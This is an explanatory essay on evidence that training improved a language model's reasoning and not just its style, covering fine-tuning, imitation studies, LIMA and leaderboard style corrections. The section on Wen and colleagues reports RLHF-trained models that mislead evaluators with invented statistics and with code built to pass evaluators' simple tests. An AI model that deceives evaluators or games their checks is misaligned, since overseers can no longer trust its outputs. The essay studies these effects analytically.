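# What evidence would establish that training changed a model's reasoning rather than its style

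## Four things that can change when a model is trained

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces the base model. Most systems the public uses have been trained further. Much of this later training aims to improve reasoning, which in this field usually means solving problems in mathematics, logic or programming that take several steps. Such training tends to raise test scores. It also changes how the model writes, adding numbered steps, remarks such as "wait, let me check that", and a generally careful tone.

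A model that scores higher and sounds careful after training may have changed in several ways. It may reason better, or it may only write as if it does. The difference matters in practice because a model that has learned only the style will get unfamiliar problems wrong, and readers won't be able to tell from its writing.

### How the further training works

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise

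−Σ log π(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the example response, and π is the probability that the model assigns to that token given everything before it. In the work they survey, each example consists of a reasoning trace (the text that a model writes while working on a problem) followed by the final answer. The sum gives every token the same weight. A "Wait" counts for as much as a digit in "8 − 3 = 5", so the objective makes no distinction between copying the manner of a trace and copying its logic.

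Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of another model, usually a stronger one. The student gets the teacher's phrasing along with the teacher's solutions.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts rather than from example responses. A program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that replaced the learned reward model of earlier reinforcement learning with a checking function. The reward often includes a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) writes the reward as v − β·KL, where v is the checker's score, KL measures the drift and β sets the size of the penalty. Neither term depends on whether the steps in the trace are sound.

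Developers often use these methods in sequence. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a short round of supervised fine-tuning, used only to make responses fit a fixed format, followed by reinforcement learning. Comparing the base model with the final model from such a pipeline measures the combined effects of a deliberate style change and the reinforcement learning.

### One problem, four explanations

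Here is a short word problem. A gardener has 5 boxes with 8 bulbs in each, and 3 bulbs in every box are rotten. How many bulbs are not rotten? The answer is 25. An easy mistake is to subtract 3 only once from the total of 40, which gives 37.

Suppose the base model, asked once, answers "37". After training, the model writes that it will go step by step, computes 8 − 3 = 5 and 5 × 5 = 25, writes that it should double-check, and ends with 25. At least four different changes could explain this.

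Training may have changed only the register, meaning the vocabulary, tone, layout and phrasing typical of a kind of text. Suppose the base model and the trained model each reach the correct answer, 25, in three attempts out of ten. The attempt before training happened to be wrong, and the attempt afterwards happened to be right. In the other seven attempts, the trained model writes equally tidy working that leads to 37.

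Elicitation means the model now more reliably uses an ability it already had. The base model removed the rotten bulbs from each box in three of ten attempts, and the trained model did so in nine.

A stronger claim is that training gave the model a procedure it previously lacked, either by creating a new one or by altering an old one. In this case, the base model always subtracted from the total, and if it ever wrote 25, it did so by luck.

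Finally, training can change what a model recalls. In this case, a problem and its answer appeared in the training text, and the model reproduces them. The steps may come from the same text, or the model may add them to an answer it would have given without them.

Training often makes more than one of these changes at once, and one change can cause another. Writing "8 − 3 = 5" on its own line gives the model an intermediate result to build on, so a new layout may itself elicit an ability the model already had. If accuracy rises for that reason, training has changed more than the register, even though it taught only layout.

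### Which of these counts as reasoning

Researchers disagree about this, sometimes without noticing. Yu and colleagues hold that training on long traces leads a model to capture "genuine problem-solving mechanics" instead of surface correlations. They state this in their definitions, before presenting any evidence, and their survey also lists severe overfitting and limited generalisation among the drawbacks of the standard method. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, takes nearly the opposite view of the same procedure, saying that supervised fine-tuning "teaches form" and reinforcement learning against a checker teaches judgment. Yet Verma titles a later chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand", which would mean that reinforcement learning elicits the judgment rather than teaching it.

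Others count an elicited ability as full reasoning that the base model already had. This view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that later training mainly selects a format for abilities that come from pre-training. *NeuReasoner* (2026) applied the idea by making extra calls to a model at inference time and comparing the results with the model's post-trained "thinking mode". In large enough models, the method matched or beat that mode on arithmetic, code generation, Bayesian reasoning and reward learning. It had trouble recovering risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty, so particular skills seem to be latent in the base model, rather than reasoning as a whole.

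Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, divide these changes differently. They call the behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget its accessible support. Training is elicitation if it reweights behaviours inside the support and creation if it enlarges the support. Stylistic alignment and format control therefore count as elicitation, as does a real gain in reliability. This grouping suits their question, but a user of the model would want to distinguish changes in style or format from gains in reliability.

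The mathematics of training on a reward with a drift penalty explains why eliciting an existing method so often looks like creating a new one. At the optimum, the odds of one response against another are the base model's odds multiplied by e^(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the base model works the bulb problem correctly in 2% of attempts and slips to 37 in 60%, odds of 1 to 30. Let a correct answer earn 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is about 7, and the slip is still about four times as likely as the correct working. With β = 0.2 the multiplier is about 148, and the correct working is about five times as likely as the slip. The model now usually succeeds, using a method it already had.

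A new procedure is easiest to recognize in an artificial setting. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a grammar of symbol rewrites so that they could check every step it wrote. Two of the rules might shorten "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a". After reinforcement learning, the model began to shorten "bae" to "a" in a single step, a valid move that never appeared in its pre-training. In the two hardest groups of test problems, with 16 problems each, the base model solved none in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

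That is good evidence that the model learned something new, though the new move compresses steps it could already take one by one. The hard problems were hard because the output limit of 256 tokens left no room for the full chain of small steps. The paper describes the base model as supplying weak ingredients that training assembled. There is therefore no sharp line between eliciting an existing ability and teaching a new procedure. Li and Liu accept this when they treat accessible support as relative to the sampling method and the computing budget.

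None of these authors argues that a change in recall counts as improved reasoning. For the other three changes, two teams could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether training had "improved reasoning", so that claim is of little use unless the team making it specifies which change it means.

### What each change predicts

The four accounts agree about the transcript in which the model reached 25. They come apart when someone alters the problem or the conditions.

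| Change | New numbers | New wording | Stylistic markers removed | Many attempts by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | No gain over the base model | No gain, though the manner persists | Accuracy holds; the impression of care goes | Same success rate as the trained model, attempt for attempt |
| Elicitation | Gain persists | Gain persists where the base model could cope with the wording | Gain persists, unless the markers trigger the ability | Correct working turns up, and the base model catches up |
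| New or altered procedure | Gain persists, including on versions the base model never solves | Gain persists if the procedure does not hang on particular phrases | Gain persists while the calculations remain | Correct working stays rare or absent |
| Recall | Gain vanishes, and the old answer may reappear | Gain shrinks as the wording departs from the stored text | Gain persists, even without any working | Depends on whether the answer was in the pre-training text |

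Two of the columns need care. Removing the markers means deleting "wait" and "let me double-check" but leaving "8 − 3 = 5" in place; removing the arithmetic too would be a different experiment. With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by accident, so the count that matters is the number of attempts with correct working. For example, a model that guessed whole numbers from 1 to 40 at random would have a 92% chance of hitting 25 at least once in a hundred attempts.

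### Evidence as a ratio of probabilities

A prediction is useful to the extent that it does not also follow from the rival accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the usual formal version of this idea. A result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than the second, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is.

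Suppose a trained model's traces contain more self-checking phrases than before, and this result had a probability of 0.9 whether training changed the reasoning or only the style. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the result gives no reason to favour either explanation. Now suppose the gain in accuracy persists when the names, objects and numbers are changed, and this result had a probability of 0.6 if the reasoning changed and 0.1 if only the style did. The ratio is 6, so a reader who started at odds of 3 to 1 against a change in reasoning should move to 2 to 1 in favour. These figures are illustrative, and probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001 would have given the same ratio. Because only the ratio matters, even a very unlikely result doesn't favour either explanation if it is equally unlikely under both.

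Each likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses. Suppose the trained model solves all five of five renumbered bulb problems. If elicitation or a new procedure gives it a 90% chance on each problem, the probability of this result is 0.59. If only its register changed, it still has the base model's 30% chance on each, and the probability is 0.0024. The result therefore favors either elicitation or a new procedure over a change of register by a ratio of 243. The ratio between elicitation and a new procedure is 1, because the result is equally probable under both.

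Ratios from separate tests multiply only if the tests are independent. If two benchmarks each give a ratio of 6, but their answers leaked through the same website, the combined ratio is not 36.

The scheme has a weakness in practice, because "the reasoning changed" is too vague to give any result an exact probability. Strict likelihoodists, the statisticians who judge evidence only by likelihood ratios, would refuse to assign one. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo makes a related objection in *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), that anyone who searches long enough will find a rival hypothesis that fits the data better. For example, "The training taught the model to solve exactly the problems that it went on to solve" fits every possible result perfectly. The remedy is to write down what each account predicts before running the test.

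### Identical behaviour from different processes

An older and more radical objection is that behaviour may not be able to settle such questions at all. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave identically, and would have done so given any other inputs, though only one was intelligent.

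Block imagines a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed messages alone. Its programmers write down every conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions are sensible. The list is enormous but finite, since a person can type only a limited number of strings in an hour. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the judge's first sentence, picks one at random and prints its next line. It then repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and any wit it shows belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

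The obvious objection to Block's example is its size. By his rough figures, an hour of talk allows some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the example only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. That reply works for a conceptual claim, but a researcher studying a trained model needs to know which process is probable in a network of known and finite size.

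The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has the stronger argument here. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) grants that Block is right in principle but shows that this matters little in practice. In Shieber's version of the test, the conversations are drawn at random from all possible ones. If a machine can respond sensibly to less than half of the possible conversations, its chance of doing so on more than three quarters of the sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, and is about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000 conversations. A machine that used stored responses to cover half the possible conversations would need a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber estimates the information capacity of the universe at 10¹²⁰ bits, rounds that up to 10²⁰⁰, and finds that even this is too little to store the responses for conversations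 of about 670 characters of English, which is less than a minute of speech.

This reply holds only if the test cases are unseen and come from a space too large to store. A published benchmark of a few hundred questions meets neither condition. A language model can easily memorize all of it, so Block's machine could actually be built for such a test. The bulb problem can easily be varied to make lookup harder. If the number of boxes and the number of bulbs per box each range from 2 to 99, with at least one rotten bulb and one sound bulb in every box, there are 475,398 versions. Using a hundred kinds of object in place of bulbs gives more than 47 million. A model that answers a random sample of those correctly is very unlikely to be looking them up.

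Unseen cases are less useful for telling compact processes apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that excluding the giant table does not exclude every other way of merely simulating intelligence. Block describes one such alternative, a machine that computes a person's replies from a theory of that person's neurons, without the giant table's enormous memory. In the bulb problem, one model may subtract the rotten bulbs in each box and then multiply, 5 × (8 − 3), while another multiplies twice and then subtracts, 5 × 8 − 5 × 3. Their answers agree on all 475,398 versions. The written steps might show which method a model used, if they match what the network computed, but checking that requires examining the network's internals before and after training.

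## ChatGPT imitators that raters took for equals

In early 2023, developers could cheaply fine-tune a small, freely available model on answers collected from ChatGPT. The developers of one such imitator, Vicuna, claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether imitators like this had acquired ChatGPT's abilities or only its style. The models it tested were weak by today's standards, and later studies found that distillation can add ability. The study is still useful because two ways of evaluating the same models gave very different results.

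### High ratings and flat scores

The researchers fine-tuned three base models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and two sizes of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. The main source of the output was about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The rest came from a research corpus of ChatGPT answers and from public chat servers.

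About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 prompts that were not in the training data. Each worker saw two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated the imitator's answer equal to ChatGPT's or better in about 70% of cases. The researchers also used GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, as a judge. Its ratings showed the same trends, with a slightly larger preference for ChatGPT.

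The researchers also ran three standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (questions about facts found in Wikipedia), and HumanEval (writing short computer programs). As the models trained on more of the broad mixture of conversations, their accuracy on all three stayed flat or fell, while their writing moved close to ChatGPT's.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After broad imitation | ChatGPT |
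|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, 7B model | 17% | 10% | 31% |
| Natural Questions accuracy, 13B model | 20% | 15% | 31% |

The ChatGPT figures in the first two rows come from comparing a second ChatGPT answer with the first, so they are roughly the best an imitator could do. The imitator learned tone most easily. After 20 million tokens of imitation data, 99% of its answers sounded authoritative, but it matched ChatGPT's use of lists only half the time.

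In one of the paper's examples, an answer can have the right layout and the wrong content. The question is how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE adjusts a model's choices according to the total reward that followed them, which is a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can compare each choice with that estimate. ChatGPT's answer opens with an overview, lists three differences and closes with a summary, and most of it is correct.

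The imitator's answer has an overview, a list of four differences and a summary too. Its first point, that actor-critic methods use a single critic whereas REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, is wrong because standard REINFORCE has no critic. The second point repeats the error for the actor, the part that chooses actions. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, but nothing in its form would make a reader new to the subject suspicious.

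We would therefore expect high ratings whether imitation had improved the content or only the presentation, so the ratings barely favour one explanation over the other. The benchmark scores are better evidence, though it takes some care to work out what they show.

### Why narrow imitation worked

The same researchers also tried imitating ChatGPT on a single kind of task. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more in the same style, with answers of a few words. After training on these, the 13B model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 20% to 27%, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The 7B model rose from 17% to 22%. Training on a far larger collection of conversations had not produced these gains.

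Gudibande and colleagues attribute the contrast to the imitation data's limited coverage. A model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and the imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the pre-training data, so it could improve only the tasks it covered heavily. They argue that developers would need an enormous and more varied imitation dataset, or a better base model, to match ChatGPT on all tasks. Their results support using a better base model, since accuracy rose steadily with base model size.

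Coverage may not be the whole explanation. Natural Questions is normally scored by exact match with a reference answer. A model trained to chat may put the right name inside a sentence and get no credit, while a model trained on answers of two or three words may gain credit for facts it had already learned. The paper attributes some of the falls in accuracy to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. Part of the fall from 20% to 15%, and part of the rise to 27%, could therefore come from a change in how the model phrases its answers. The rest of the rise could come from eliciting facts that LLaMA had stored in pre-training, or from new facts in the 6,000 examples, so the scores could have changed this way without any improvement in inference.

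The benchmarks test knowledge and coding at least as much as inference. Natural Questions is almost entirely recall, many MMLU questions depend on knowing a fact, and HumanEval requires familiarity with a programming language. A model could get better at the bulb problem without learning what a critic is. The flat scores are therefore good evidence that broad imitation added little knowledge or programming skill, but weaker evidence that it left multi-step reasoning unchanged.

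The ratings and the benchmarks also covered different prompts. The researchers removed coding questions from the human comparison because crowd workers could not review them reliably. They did not report how many of the workers' preferred answers were wrong. To show that training makes wrong answers more convincing, researchers have to grade the same answers for both correctness and approval.

### Measuring approval of wrong answers

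Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF, developers collect human judgements of a model's outputs, usually train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to get high predicted scores. The risk is that the first model can raise its score by making its answers look right without making them more accurate.

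In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The second task was to write programs, each of which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests in the benchmark, 34 on average. Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers had already fine-tuned each one on examples of its task, so comparing each model before and after RLHF isolates the effect of RLHF.

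The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, and the other was trained on human judgements of answers to this kind of question. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests.

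Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model had produced each output. Correctness barely rose under any of the three rewards.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
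|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the most direct evidence. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. Wen and colleagues also checked several other explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after RLHF, so the effect did not come from a gullible few. Evaluators did not try less hard either. On the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model misled evaluators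 far less often, so the training method was working.

Some of what the model learned goes beyond style. On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions were more plausible, including made-up statistics. The later arguments also stuck to one answer, while the earlier ones sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF. The training had taught the model to pass the kind of check that evaluators use, which changed what the programs do as well as how they look.

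The models were small and the evaluators had limited time, so people with more time or expertise might have caught more of the errors. The evaluators also gave only an overall verdict, though asking for more detail does not necessarily help. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. To address this, the paper had judges rate accuracy and other qualities separately. This considerably improved language models' judgements, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

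### How a leaderboard corrects for style

Chatbot Arena has faced the same problem on a much larger scale. The site, which has since operated as LMArena and then Arena, shows a user two answers to a prompt from anonymous models and asks which is better. It turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

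P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The site estimates the strengths from the votes with logistic regression, a standard method for measuring how several factors affect the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

Since the formula contains nothing about style, a model that wins votes by writing longer answers gets a higher strength. In August 2024 the group that ran the site added terms for style, as described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The formula became

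P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature, and each g measures how much that feature sways voters. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The group then rescales each feature so that the values of g are comparable.

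Correcting for length alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is wordy and B is terse, and they meet in 1,000 battles. For simplicity, let z be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is.

- A's answer is longer in 800 battles, and A wins 440 of them (55%).
- B's answer is longer in 200 battles, and A wins 85 of them (42.5%).

A wins 525 battles in all. Without the correction, a − b is the logarithm of 525/475, or 0.10, and A ranks first. With the correction, the regression has to fit both groups. The log-odds of A winning are 0.20 in the first group and −0.30 in the second, so a − b + g = 0.20 and a − b − g = −0.30. Solving these gives g = 0.25 and a − b = −0.05. If the two answers were equally long, A would win about 48.7% of the time, so B now ranks first.

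The g of 0.25 is realistic, since LMSYS estimated 0.249 for length, though only 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. After correcting for these features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The rankings also depend on which features the regression includes. Claude 3 Opus came 14th with a correction for length alone and 8th with one for formatting alone.

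### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Along with claims about the model's coding and reasoning, the announcement cited an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version ranked second on LMArena's leaderboard, but it was not the one Meta had released.

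Three days later LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that the submitted model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, changed its policies and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd by 12 April. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the submitted version consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in those battles.

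Meta told reporters that it experiments with all sorts of versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid custom versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. Some critics had also accused Meta of training on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied this and attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that had not yet set the model up properly.

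The style correction had caught part of the problem, moving the submitted version from 2nd to 5th. If the two versions were equally good in substance, a perfect correction would have put the submitted version much nearer to 32nd. But nobody outside Meta could confirm that they were equally good, and customising a model for chat may also make its answers more useful. Ranks also exaggerate the difference because, as The Decoder noted, neighbouring models often have very close scores.

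The released model did respectably on tests with answer keys, so its 32nd place in the voters' ranking does not mean that it reasoned badly. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models that the research group was tracking at the time of release, on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The two ranks are not directly comparable because the lists cover different sets of models.

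Luck may also have raised the submitted version's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested as many as 27 private variants on the site in a single month before the release, and that developers could choose which scores to make public. If 27 variants were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 10 points, chance alone would put the highest score about 20 points above the variants' true level on average. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. Arena has disputed parts of the paper and defended the integrity of its platform.

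In an experiment reported in the same paper, a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from prompts similar to Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data in the training mixture rose from zero to 70%. Singh and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the leaderboard. The win rate alone cannot show how much of the gain came from pleasing the judge and how much from answering that kind of question better.

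Since September 2025, Arena has labeled a model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive if it tested the model anonymously before release, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. New votes will gradually remove an advantage due to luck, but not one due to emoticons, because the new voters are likely to enjoy those as much as the old ones did.

### What the correction misses and what it removes by mistake

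A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. The 2024 version counted headers, lists, bold passages and tokens, so it could adjust for the submitted Maverick's emoticons only where they made an answer longer. LMArena later added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for battles that start in the middle of a conversation. One adjusts for voters' bias towards the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the same organisation as the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects for loading time, length and formatting.

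Adding terms helps only with things that a program can measure. GPT-4 could label the authoritative tone of the ChatGPT imitators, but a crude measure would leave some of the tone's effect behind. Invented statistics like those in the study by Wen and colleagues are harder to measure, because counting them requires checking the facts, and the votes were supposed to replace that work.

The effect of a feature can also vary with the task. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models answered using web search. It returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

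The correction can also remove too much. In the example with 1,000 battles, suppose A's answers are longer because A writes out its working. On the bulb problem it writes "8 − 3 = 5" and "5 × 5 = 25" where B writes only "37", and A wins more often when its answer is longer because more of those answers are right. The votes and the lengths are the same as before, so the regression attributes the benefit of correct working to a preference for long answers, still gives a − b = −0.05, and ranks A second.

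LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step explanations, which may increase both length and quality. Arena makes the same point about sentiment, since more positive answers may also be better. For reasoning models, the problem is central to the comparison, because training a model to work in steps usually lengthens its answers too.

More votes of the same kind would not separate the two effects. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials in which the researchers would control length and formatting. They could write a longer version of an answer, with the same steps and result, and show each version to randomly chosen voters. Any difference in the votes would then come from the presentation.

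## Whether a thousand examples can teach more than a format

Gudibande and colleagues concluded from a failed attempt at imitation that a language model gets most of its ability from pre-training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues reached much the same view in *LIMA* (2023) from a successful experiment. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 prompts and responses, and people often rated its answers as highly as those of the leading commercial chatbots.

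"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (the later training that turns the model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. If the hypothesis also applied to reasoning, almost any gain from fine-tuning would have to come from a change in style or from eliciting an ability the model already had.

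### The early evidence

Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. The researchers wrote 200 themselves, in a uniform helpful tone, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many examples of the same kind, ChatGPT's ratings of its answers stayed flat. But adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45% to 76%.

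All of this evidence consists of ratings, mostly of responses to requests for advice, recipes, stories and the like, so it shows only that a model needs few examples to learn the qualities raters notice.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared fine-tuned models with their base models token by token. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model chose. With Llama-2 7B, that token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, only 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three, and many of those were words like "However", "Here" and "cannot".

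Counting the tokens that fine-tuning shifted gives good evidence about where the facts in an answer come from, but weak evidence about reasoning. Suppose the fine-tuned model begins the bulb problem with "8 − 3" where the base model would have begun with "5 × 8". Given "8 − 3", the base model will probably continue with "= 5" and then multiply correctly. Perhaps one token in thirty would count as shifted, although that token changes the answer from 37 to 25.

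Lin and colleagues also got assistant-like answers from base models without further training, using a prompt with instructions and three sample answers. GPT-based judges gave Mistral-7B 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, against 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. But the open models remained weak at mathematics and coding, and Lin and colleagues say these tasks may still need fine-tuning. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* later found that base models could closely match fine-tuned models' answers when the prompt included examples and hints about what to say. The hints supply some of the content, so this result doesn't show that the base models would have produced it without them.

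### Counting format errors and reasoning errors separately

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with answer keys. For each of two tasks, they fine-tuned the base model Llama-3 8B on 100 examples, on 1,000 and on a full training set. GSM8K contains school word problems much like the one about bulbs, with about 7,500 for training. SubQA contains questions that need two facts in sequence, such as which government post the star of a certain film held. It had 2,700 training examples and only 100 test questions.

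Every training response gave a series of sub-questions with answers, then a marker, then the final answer. The researchers had GPT-4o check each model's wrong responses for departures from this layout, for reasoning errors in any step and, on the mathematics problems, for arithmetic errors. They used a separate prompt for each kind of error, and a response could have more than one kind.

Formatting errors fell with the first 100 examples and then levelled off. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. Accuracy kept rising too, roughly along the curve

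P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B the fitted values are a = 19.47 and b = 7.66 on GSM8K, and a = 11.54 and b = 7.77 on SubQA. These give the following figures.

| Training examples | GSM8K accuracy | Wrong answers on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions | SubQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
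| 100 | 36% | 850 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 690 | 28% |
| Full set | 62% | 500 | 32% |

The fit is only approximate. The measured accuracies at 1,000 examples were 46.5% and 36%. On GSM8K, accuracy rises by a factor of about 1.35 with each tenfold increase in examples. The curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it has to flatten before then, but 7,500 examples were too few to show where.

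On this curve, the number of wrong answers falls by about 350 after the model has learned the layout, which a change in style can't explain. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the GSM8K models on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend. This is evidence against the idea that the models were recalling leaked test questions.

Their other argument is weaker. They report that reasoning errors track total errors more closely than formatting errors do (r² of 0.98 against 0.93 on GSM8K). But the comparison uses only four versions of the model, and if most wrong answers contain a reasoning error, the two counts will rise and fall together almost automatically. GPT-4o had also been told that each mathematics response was wrong before it checked for faulty reasoning, which may have made it more likely to find some. The rise in accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't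 depend on GPT-4o's labels.

None of this shows whether training elicited an ability the base model already had or taught it a new procedure. The paper leaves both possibilities open, saying that models can improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Finding out which happened would require running the base model many times on the same problems.

The study also ran a LIMA-style evaluation on questions with known answers, comparing a Llama-3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of the GSM8K test questions right, and the GSM8K-trained model got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own instructions, chose the LIMA-trained model's response 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K-trained model's 0.24% of the time. On SubQA the judge did choose the more accurate model, so ratings are not always misleading.

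A further experiment tested Llama-3 8B on questions about 100 news events from after its pre-training, with a description of the relevant event in the prompt. Fine-tuning on a version of SubQA that contained none of these events raised accuracy on two-step questions from 34% to 71%. Accuracy also rose from 49% to 86% on direct questions, where the model only had to read the answer out of the prompt. As a rough correction, dividing two-step accuracy by direct-question accuracy gives 69% before fine-tuning and 83% after. Much of the improvement on two-step questions was therefore in reading and answering the question at all, rather than in inference.

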